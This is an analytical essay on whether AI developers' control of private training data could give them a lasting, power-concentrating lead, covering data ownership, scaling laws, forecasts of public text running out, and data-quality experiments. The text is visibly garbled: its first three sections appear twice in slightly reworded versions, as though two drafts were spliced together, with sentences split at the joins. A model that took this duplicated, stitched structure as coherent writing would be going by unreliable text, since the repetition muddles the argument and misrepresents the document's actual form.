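# Training data and AI capability advantage: does hoarding data concentrate power among developers?

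## The claim, and the kinds of data it is about

Training data is the text, images, recordings, tasks and feedback from which an AI model learns. Some writers on competition policy and on AI safety argue that whoever controls large private stores of it will gain a lead in advanced AI that others cannot close, and that this lead could become a dangerous concentration of power. Others reply that data is too plentiful, and too easy to copy or replace, for that to happen. Before chatbots, competition authorities debated a version of this question about search engines and social networks, whose users supply data by using them. The dispute has intensified as AI developers work through the freely available web and start paying for material that was never on it.

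### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect raw data and clean it by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful content. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights whenever it makes a wrong prediction. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not adapted to a particular task.

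Post-training refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples in a chosen field. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored better. People can score the attempts, and in mathematics and programming an automatic check can do it. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, whereas earlier improvements came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining data. If that is right, hard tasks with reliable graders may now be more valuable data than additional prose.

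Developers put such tasks in a reinforcement learning environment, where the model can act and a grader can judge the result. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy these environments. A typical one contains a software project with some failing tests; the model has to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests. Another is a working copy of Excel, in which the model builds a pivot table and the grader compares it with a reference solution. The model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent to begin with, and one source suggested that a developer might discard a task at around 70 per cent. A stock of tasks therefore becomes less useful as models improve, and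 after a year it may be worth more to a developer that is behind than to the one that paid for it.

Synthetic data and distillation both reduce the need for human-made training data. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has written or transformed. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model so that it gains some of that model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples, and add that distillation alone cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

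### Who controls the data

*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) has the most developed classification of training data by who controls it. Radsch directs a centre for journalism at the Open Markets Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against monopoly. The paper distinguishes four categories: a firm's own data, data it licenses, public data from outside the firm, and synthetic data. Material that developers commission from human experts doesn't fit neatly into any of these, so it makes sense to count it as a fifth.

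A developer's own data includes search queries, usage logs, chatbot conversations and whatever people post on its services. Google can train on YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, and X has passed its users' posts to xAI for the Grok model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to strong Chinese models, says that companies gain such data as a by-product of serving customers and that nobody can buy or easily replicate it. It also says that the Chinese conglomerates Alibaba and Tencent have private data comparable to that of the US incumbents.

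Licensed data comes from an outside owner under contract. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists many such deals, including News Corp's with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years. It also gives examples of commissioned data, which is created for a paying buyer. The company Mercor, for instance, connects AI developers with specialists who write material in their own fields. The contract determines who controls the result, because a vendor may sell the same work to one developer or to several.

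Everyone started from public web data. The standard example is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Text that anyone can read, such as a news article, may still be under copyright, and Radsch points out that this legal uncertainty favours firms that can afford to be sued.

Synthetic data is harder to classify. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an open pretraining corpus that its developers generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. This seems to help small developers. Radsch is sceptical of synthetic data as an equaliser, because only a capable model can write it well and capable models have so far needed large amounts of the other kinds of data. I think both points are only partly right. The seed material for SYNTH is tiny and public, but any model able to expand it has already learned from far more than 50,000 articles.

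## The claim, and the kinds of data it is about

Training data is the text, images, recordings, tasks and feedback from which an AI model learns. Some writers on competition policy and AI safety argue that whoever controls large private stores of it will gain a lead in advanced AI that others cannot close, and that this lead could become a dangerous concentration of power. Others reply that data is too plentiful, and too easy to copy or replace, to give anyone such a lead. Before chatbots, competition authorities debated a similar claim about search engines and social networks, whose users supply data simply by using them. The dispute has intensified as AI developers work through the freely available web and start paying for material that was never on it.

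### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes how AI models are developed in stages. Developers first collect raw data and clean it by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful content. During pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't designed for a particular task.

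Post-training refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples in a chosen field. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the higher-scoring attempts. The scores can come from people rating answers or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements used to come mostly from bigger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. If that is right, the most valuable data may now be hard tasks with reliable graders.

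Developers place such tasks in a reinforcement learning environment, where the model can act and a grader can judge the result. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people from companies that build or use these environments. A typical environment contains a software project with some failing tests; the model has to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests. Another is a working copy of Excel, in which the model builds a pivot table and the grader compares it with a reference solution. The model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and a developer might discard a task once the rate reaches about 70 per cent. A stock of tasks therefore becomes too easy as models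 improve, and after a year it may be worth more to a developer that is behind than to the one that paid for it.

Two techniques reduce the need for human-made data. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has written or transformed. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model to give it some of the stronger model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples, but add that distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs an existing model to copy.

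### Who controls the data

*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) has the most developed classification of training data by who controls it. Radsch directs a centre for journalism at the Open Markets Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against monopoly. The paper distinguishes four categories: a firm's own data, data it licenses, public data from outside the firm, and synthetic data. Material that developers commission from human experts doesn't fit neatly into any of these, so it makes sense to count it as a fifth.

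A developer's own data includes search queries, usage logs, chatbot conversations and whatever people post on its services. Google can train on YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, and X has passed its users' posts to xAI for the Grok model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to new Chinese models, describes this kind of data as a by-product of serving customers and says that nobody can buy it or easily replicate it. According to the study, the Chinese conglomerates Alibaba and Tencent have private stores of data comparable to those of the US incumbents.

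Licensed data comes from an outside owner under contract. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) catalogues such deals, including News Corp's with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years. The paper also gives examples of commissioned data, which a buyer pays to have created. The company Mercor, for instance, connects AI developers with specialists who write material in their own fields. Who controls commissioned data depends on the contract, because a vendor may sell the same work to one developer or to several.

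Nearly every developer started from public web data, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A news article that anyone can read may still be under copyright, and Radsch points out that the resulting legal uncertainty favours firms that can afford lawsuits.

It is harder to say whether synthetic data favours large or small developers. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an open pretraining corpus that its developers expanded from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, an approach that might help small developers. Radsch is sceptical that synthetic data will narrow the gap between developers, because only a capable model can write it well, and capable models have so far needed large amounts of other kinds of data. This objection still partly applies to SYNTH. Its seed material is small and public, but any model able to expand it has already learned from far more than 50,000 articles.

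Radsch also distinguishes between holding data, controlling its flow, and generating more of it. Holdings are archives, logs and licensed collections. Control over flow is the power to decide who else gets access and on what terms. Generation happens through a data feedback loop, in which people's use of a product produces new data that its owner feeds into the next version.

A company can control the flow of data without owning it. Cloudflare, which routes about a fifth of the world's web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default on sites whose content it does not own. Google has leverage over publishers because, according to Radsch, they cannot keep their pages out of its AI features without risking their visibility in search. Reddit licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI, so neither had exclusive use of them for training, but after the Google deal it shut out other search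 engines and only Google could index the site. Radsch argues that market power comes from combining these layers, each of which strengthens the others. The examples make this plausible, but the larger claim also needs a measure of how much each layer improves a model, which they do not provide.

### Having, hoarding and leading

A developer hoards data when it keeps rivals from having the same data, whether by secrecy, exclusive contract or technical blocking. The economics of data make this hard. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe data as nonrival, meaning that one firm's use leaves just as much for others, and as only partly excludable, meaning that an owner can restrict access but copies are easy to make. Selling data is also awkward because a buyer cannot judge a dataset without looking at it, and looking makes copying possible. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal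 for a reinforcement learning environment costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

It is unclear how common hoarding by contract is, since most terms are confidential. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that deals for exclusive access are beginning to appear. Radsch, who is more worried about data monopolies than most, reviewed the publicly known deals between content owners and developers and found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare". Blocking access to data does not always keep developers from using it either. In an earlier essay, *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's Too Late* (2024), Radsch recounts reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and Nvidia had all trained on YouTube material, even though YouTube's terms of service forbid it.

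A bottleneck is also different from an advantage. If every developer runs short of good text at the same time, progress slows but their ranking stays the same. Barber and Denain describe good tasks as this kind of industry-wide bottleneck. The AI researcher Will DePue goes further in *A Stargate for Data*, arguing that AI has entered a "data-limited regime" and that data will be "a major moat". DePue connects the two claims by arguing that models used to resemble one another because developers trained them on much the same internet, and that they will diverge as each developer collects its own material. On this view, compute is a commodity that everyone buys from the same suppliers.

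DePue cites OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity as evidence, and attributes both largely to focused data collection. If this is correct, each company has a commercial advantage in one field, and customers can choose between them. Writers on AI safety worry instead about a decisive lead, one so large and lasting that neither rivals nor governments could any longer check its holder.

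### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the claim needs all of the following to be true.

| | Premise | How it could fail on its own | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data limits progress | More or better data adds little | Scaling laws; experiments that train the same model on different data |
| 2 | Its holder can keep it from rivals | Owners sell to several buyers, or copies leak | Contracts and prices; records of courts and regulators |
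| 3 | Nothing substitutes for it well enough | Synthetic data, distillation or another source does the job | Training experiments; fields that the web does not cover |
| 4 | The advantage lasts or grows | Rivals catch up, or the data goes stale | Comparisons of developers over time; studies of learning from users |
| 5 | The resulting lead in AI converts into power over others | Rivals, customers or governments keep the holder in check | Scenario analysis; the record of regulation so far |

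If each premise independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument would have about a 17 per cent chance. The premises are not independent (an advantage with no substitute is also more likely to last), so the true figure would be higher. Still, people often quote strong evidence for one premise as if it settled the others. For instance, Patel and Han estimate in *pretraining progress is mostly data* that better data raised training efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, against 3.7-fold for better model designs. This supports the first premise but leaves open whether anyone can keep such data private.

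*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, comes closest to asserting the whole chain. It argues that only a handful of companies can afford the data and hardware for frontier models, that more data brings better models, more users and then more data, and that the resulting concentration of power will be nearly impossible to reverse. But it treats data and compute together, so a reader cannot tell how much the argument depends on data. Radsch's 2024 essay describes a "potentially insurmountable advantage" for incumbents, by which it means market power. DePue applies the claim to countries, treating data as a strategic asset and suggesting that China might mobilise to collect it faster than the United States.

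The newest variant of the claim concerns data from business customers. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, warn that AI companies could learn from what other firms type into their models, extend their lead over freely available alternatives, and then enter those firms' markets. They say that nobody outside the companies knows whether this is happening, and that the strategy could fail if the valuable knowledge is tacit or if several frontier developers remain equally capable.

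Abbott and Marar (2025) make the fullest case against the claim in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*. They argue that new developers can license, scrape, buy or synthesise the data they need, and that having the right data for a purpose matters more than having a lot of it. Abbott (2026) adds in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* that data can be valuable without being essential. The main evidence is the shrinking performance gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On some benchmarks, the gap fell from 8.04 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025. Abbott reasons that a decisive data advantage would have kept it steady or widened it.

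This is a fair test of the fourth premise, with two weaknesses. First, the figures stop before the heavy spending on reinforcement learning environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Second, if open-weight developers caught up by distilling closed models, then the data did matter, but its holders failed to keep the benefit to themselves. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the durability of private interaction data depends on this same issue. Frontier developers now throttle customers who seem to be harvesting outputs in bulk, and the study calls the outcome an open empirical question.

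Another objection is that some developers do lead, but because of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that most of the advance at the frontier came from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and that shared and proprietary techniques contributed only modestly. This contradicts DePue's view that compute is the commodity and data is the moat. However, the study also finds that proprietary factors meaningfully affect how efficiently developers turn compute into performance, and private datasets could be one of those factors.

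## Scaling laws and forecasts: how much more data is worth

Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how far data limits progress. They train many small models on different amounts of text, fit a formula (the scaling law) to the results, and use it to predict how a much larger training run would turn out. Most scaling laws now in use derive from the one Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues set out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

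### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.80 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink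 as N and D grow.

The formula implies diminishing returns to data. With the original coefficients, each doubling of D removes about 18 per cent of the remaining data penalty, so each one lowers the loss by less than the last. Going from 15 billion to 30 billion tokens cuts the loss by 0.093, while going from 15 trillion to 30 trillion cuts it by 0.013.

The law also increased the demand for data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and that existing models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used about the same compute but only 300 billion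 tokens.

The coefficients are less certain than the general shape. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. The original team confirmed that its optimiser had stopped too early. The published exponents had also been rounded enough to distort the predictions. The new fit implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, while the original coefficients imply about 70.

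### Two developers with equal models

Suppose two developers each train a model with one trillion parameters. The data-poor developer has 15 trillion tokens, and the data-rich developer has 30 trillion or, in a more extreme case, 150 trillion. The model penalty is the same for both, so only the data penalty differs. The original coefficients for the data penalty are B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849, and the refitted ones are B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

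| Training tokens | Data penalty, original | Gain over 15 trillion | Data penalty, refitted | Gain over 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.0724 | – | 0.0316 | – |
| 30 trillion | 0.0594 | 0.0130 | 0.0245 | 0.0071 |
| 150 trillion | 0.0376 | 0.0348 | 0.0136 | 0.0180 |

The refit roughly halves the value of the extra data. Either way, the gain is small relative to the total loss of about 1.8 or 1.9. Doubling the data reduces that loss by 0.7 per cent with the original coefficients and 0.4 per cent with the refitted ones.

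The choice of coefficients matters more for whether compute can make up for missing data. Training on 30 trillion tokens takes twice as much compute as training on 15 trillion. If the data-poor developer spent that much on a model with two trillion parameters, it would recover a little over half of its deficit according to the original coefficients, and nearly all of it according to the refit. Against a tenfold data lead, the refit implies that a model about ten times larger would catch up. The original coefficients imply that no model, however large, would quite manage it. (The data-rich developer could respond by dividing its own compute better between model and data, which by the refit would put it ahead again by about 0.004.)

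The refit is more credible because it fits the recovered data better and agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. But its estimate of B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half the estimate. The example also extrapolates to 30 to 300 times more tokens than the largest original experiment used. The form of the equation is open to question too. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that, on one set of training runs, had less than half the error of Hoffmann and colleagues' form when extrapolated to larger datasets.

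### From loss to ability

A difference of 0.035 in loss is easier to interpret beside a known improvement, such as the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. By the formula, that step reduced loss by 0.046 with the original coefficients and 0.026 with the refitted ones. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, which was more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. In the example, a tenfold data lead reduces loss by 70 to 75 per cent as much as that step did, and a twofold lead by about 28 per cent as much, with either set of coefficients. This suggests that a tenfold lead in ordinary text would be noticeable but far from decisive.

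The comparison is rough, because a given fall in loss need not bring the same gain in ability at every level, and sometimes it brings none. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues compared models trained with the same compute and the same stock of text. One model had a clearly lower perplexity (another way of expressing loss) than another, at 19.3 against 20.4, but did slightly worse on average across 19 language tasks.

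Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. A collection of expert legal reasoning might greatly improve a model's legal work and barely change its average loss on web pages. The formula assumes that increasing D adds more of the same kind of text, so it can estimate the value of that extra text but not the value of data that rivals lack altogether.

### When the text is fixed and compute is not

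Hoffmann and colleagues' law assumes that a model sees every token once. A developer that runs short of text can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, using models of up to 8.7 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens, counting repeats. A model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They call the effect of up to four passes negligible. That is fair at the scale they tested, although 0.5 per cent is about what the data-rich developer in the example gained by doubling its data.

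They replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U·τ·(1 − e^(−R/τ))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and τ is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes count as 3.7 times the distinct text in fresh data, and sixteen count as about 10.5 times. The total never exceeds 16 times the distinct text, however many passes the model makes. A matching adjustment reduces the value of extra parameters when a model is too large for its dataset.

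Repetition would help the data-poor developer a great deal. Two passes over 15 trillion tokens would count as 29.5 trillion fresh tokens, which almost closes a twofold gap without using more compute than the data-rich developer. Matching 150 trillion fresh tokens would take about 15 passes, and roughly 50% more compute than training once on the fresh tokens. But the data-rich developer can repeat its text too. With unlimited compute, each developer's effective data would approach 16 times its own stock, which would restore the original ratio between them.

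This formula never predicts that repetition does harm, but in practice a model eventually overfits. It memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) includes an extreme case with only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. The loss on new text was lowest after about five passes, at around 4.9, and rose to more than 7.6 after 32 passes.

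Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

The new term is zero when the model makes a single pass. P sets the term's overall size, and δ, γ and κ are further fitted exponents. In the simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, so it grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per distinct token. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens and up to 16 passes. They found that δ is greater than 1, so each additional pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

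The two laws lead to different advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend spending most extra compute on more passes, while Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond some point it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget. Using their own law, they trained a model with 2.2 billion parameters for three passes, and it reached a perplexity of 17.7. Muennighoff and colleagues' law led to a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which reached 19.3.

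The overfitting penalty depends on how the model is trained. Lovelace and colleagues cut P by about 70 per cent by strengthening weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. Under their law, the lowest achievable loss with 100 million distinct tokens starts to rise once compute passes a modest level. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, removed that effect by retuning the settings at each scale and averaging the predictions of several models. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found settings under which a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 32 passes, but estimated that the same approach could take more than 20 years for a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens. All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, so it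 is uncertain how many passes would still help at that scale.

### When public text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the best-known forecast of a shortage, compares the supply of public text written by people with the amount developers are likely to use.

To estimate the supply, Villalobos and colleagues looked up how many results Google reported for words of known frequency, and inferred that Google indexes about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. They estimated a raw stock of about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. To adjust this figure, they assumed that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after the removal of duplicates, is good enough to train on, and that training on the remainder repeatedly makes it worth three to five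 times as much.

According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes the benefit of repeating data in training, though people often quote it as if it were an amount of distinct text. Dividing by three to five to remove that benefit leaves roughly 60 trillion to 100 trillion distinct, usable tokens.

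To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One continued the historical growth in dataset sizes, about 2.4-fold a year, starting from around 10 trillion tokens. The other projected developers' compute and used the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to estimate how much text they would want. In the median case, demand reaches supply in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

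The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers train their models. Many train smaller models on more text than is optimal under the scaling law, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they do this by a factor of five, the stock runs out in 2027. At a factor of 100, it would have run out in 2025.

In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, Epoch AI estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It says it revised the estimate because carefully filtered web pages proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models could be trained on the same text more than once without much harm to performance. Another improvement in filtering or training could delay the date again.

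Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the forecast since 2024. Its article still gives the June 2024 figures, and the recent entries in its *Data Insights*, which run to November 2026, cover other subjects such as chips, benchmarks and the use of AI in research.

Dataset sizes kept up with the forecast at first, but publicly available figures suggest they then fell behind. Epoch AI's list of models shows Meta using 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024. A year later, Meta used 30 trillion for Llama 4 and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3 would have meant 36 trillion by then and 86 trillion by April 2026, but the known figures for 2026 are much lower. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, from the newsletter recodechinaai, gives 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for V4, according to yayajjiang's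 summary, *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report* (2026). Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that competes with leading open-weight models after pretraining on only 12.5 trillion.

(Epoch AI's list also has 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this looks like a calculation from estimated compute rather than a disclosed figure.)

This levelling off could mean that good public text is already becoming scarce. It could equally mean that developers now get more from post-training, or that Chinese companies have too little compute to use more text. The dataset sizes of the most advanced closed models would be the best evidence, but developers generally do not publish them.

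Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 operations, a hundredth of the amount forecast to use up the public stock of text. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* finds that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be feasible by the end of the decade, so text may limit developers before chips and electricity do.

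Progress would not stop as soon as the text ran out. Epoch AI calculates from Hoffmann and colleagues' law that, with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before the gains levelled off. Villalobos and colleagues also expect synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training to relieve the shortage. They estimate that paying people to write more general text would not help much, because 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

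### How much text is private

A shortage of public text would make private text more valuable. While good web pages are left, a developer without private text, such as messages, can train on more of the web, so private text is worth little more than the free text it would replace. Once developers have used the web, the alternatives to private text are repeating data, training larger models and generating synthetic data, all of which cost money or work less well. Holders of private text can then charge more for it, or keep an advantage by not selling. Most developers can also use public text, although more websites now block crawlers, whereas a private archive usually has a single holder.

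When the forecast came out, Fortune (2024) reported that a shortage would pressure companies to use emails and text messages. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects the idea that data is exhausted. It answers Elon Musk's claim that AI had used up all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's talk of "peak data", by saying that almost all models have drawn on the public web.

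Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text and other material lies on each side of that line. Their figures are raw stocks, not adjusted for quality.

| Stock | Estimate, trillions of tokens | Main holder |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | Free to download |
| Web pages indexed by Google | 510 | Many site owners |
| Images | 300 (text equivalent) | Many |
| Video | 1,350 (text equivalent) | Many; YouTube is the largest site |
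| Facebook posts and comments | 100 | Meta |
| Instagram posts | 8 | Meta |
| Twitter posts | 17 | X |
| All closed platforms together | 760 | Several companies |
| Instant messages | More than 1,000 | Meta runs the apps behind the estimate |
| One year of email | 625 | Email services and their users |

The private figures are rough. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on Facebook by multiplying its roughly three billion users by the average number of posts and comments per user and the average length of each. They then divided the result by Facebook's share of web traffic to estimate a total for all closed platforms. This method gives a total of 3,000 trillion using Facebook's numbers, but 140 trillion using those of Reddit, a public site they included as a check. They say these estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

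The message estimate starts from the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020, at 4.5 tokens each, or 165 trillion tokens a year. This seems to contain a small error, because the average message had 5.66 words and a token is about 0.8 of a word, so each message should be about 7 tokens and the annual total about 260 trillion. The email estimate assumes that only a tenth of emails are unique and that each has 50 words.

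Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of the data from closed platforms and private messages. Training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages, and nobody has properly documented the quality of messages. The data also belongs to companies with competing interests, so no single training run is likely to include all of it. Even if one did, adding this data to the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

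Fragmentation is less reassuring if the worry is that one company will pull ahead. By these estimates, Meta alone holds more than 1,100 trillion tokens, about twice as much raw text as the indexed web. If Meta could lawfully train on all of it, if it were as useful as web text, and if every rival had only the public stock of 300 trillion effective tokens, Meta would have roughly three times as much data as anyone else. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, Meta's loss would then be lower by 0.008 with the original coefficients and 0.003 with the refitted ones, in both cases less than a fifth of the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. Even on these generous assumptions, volume alone would give Meta only a modest lead. A larger lead would have to come from what the private text contains, such as skills or knowledge that models cannot learn from public text.

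## Training experiments: what different data does to the same model

The scaling laws measure data by the number of tokens, so they do not show how much a different kind of text would help a model. Researchers can measure that directly by training the same model on different datasets and comparing what the resulting models can do. Similar experiments show how well a developer can do without data its rivals hold.

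### Seven years of models, seven years of data

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a test that separates the effect of better data from the effect of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published model recipe (an architecture and its training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on much larger web crawls and more sophisticated filtering.

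Patel and Han trained models with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, and at 3.16 × 10^18 they tested all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss for the comparison because it depends on which text a model is predicting.

They expressed the results as compute multipliers. To find one, they plotted score against compute for an old dataset and a new one, picked a score on the old curve, and found the least compute at which the new curve reached it. If reaching that score takes 10^19 operations with the old dataset and 8.3 × 10^17 with the new one, the multiplier is 12, because the new data requires a twelfth of the compute.

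The gains quoted earlier, 12-fold for data and 3.7-fold for model recipes, are the multipliers at the largest budget. Over six years, they average 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold for recipes. The two gains overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than their product. Patel and Han put it at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. On these numbers, a developer that upgraded both its data and its recipe gained only a little more than one that upgraded its data alone.

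The largest of these runs used about one fifty-millionth of the compute of the largest known training run, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different balance at that scale. Small models have little capacity, so what goes into them matters a lot, whereas a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to repeat dozens of times. And much of the research on models went into making huge training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments in which the advantage of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. So at the frontier, the 3.7 figure for models is probably too low, and the 12.0 figure for data may be too high.

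The ranking of datasets also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that the Pile's specialized material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have ranked higher than OpenWebText on a test of patent law.

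Every dataset in the experiment was public, and most were different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. The 12-fold gain therefore came from better ways of extracting and filtering text that was open to everyone. This is good evidence that data matters, but it doesn't show that hoarding data gives a developer an advantage. A developer could, however, keep its filtering method secret. If its methods were a year ahead of public practice, then at a gain of 1.51-fold a year the advantage would be equivalent to about 50% more training compute, which is how much frontier training compute grows in roughly three months.

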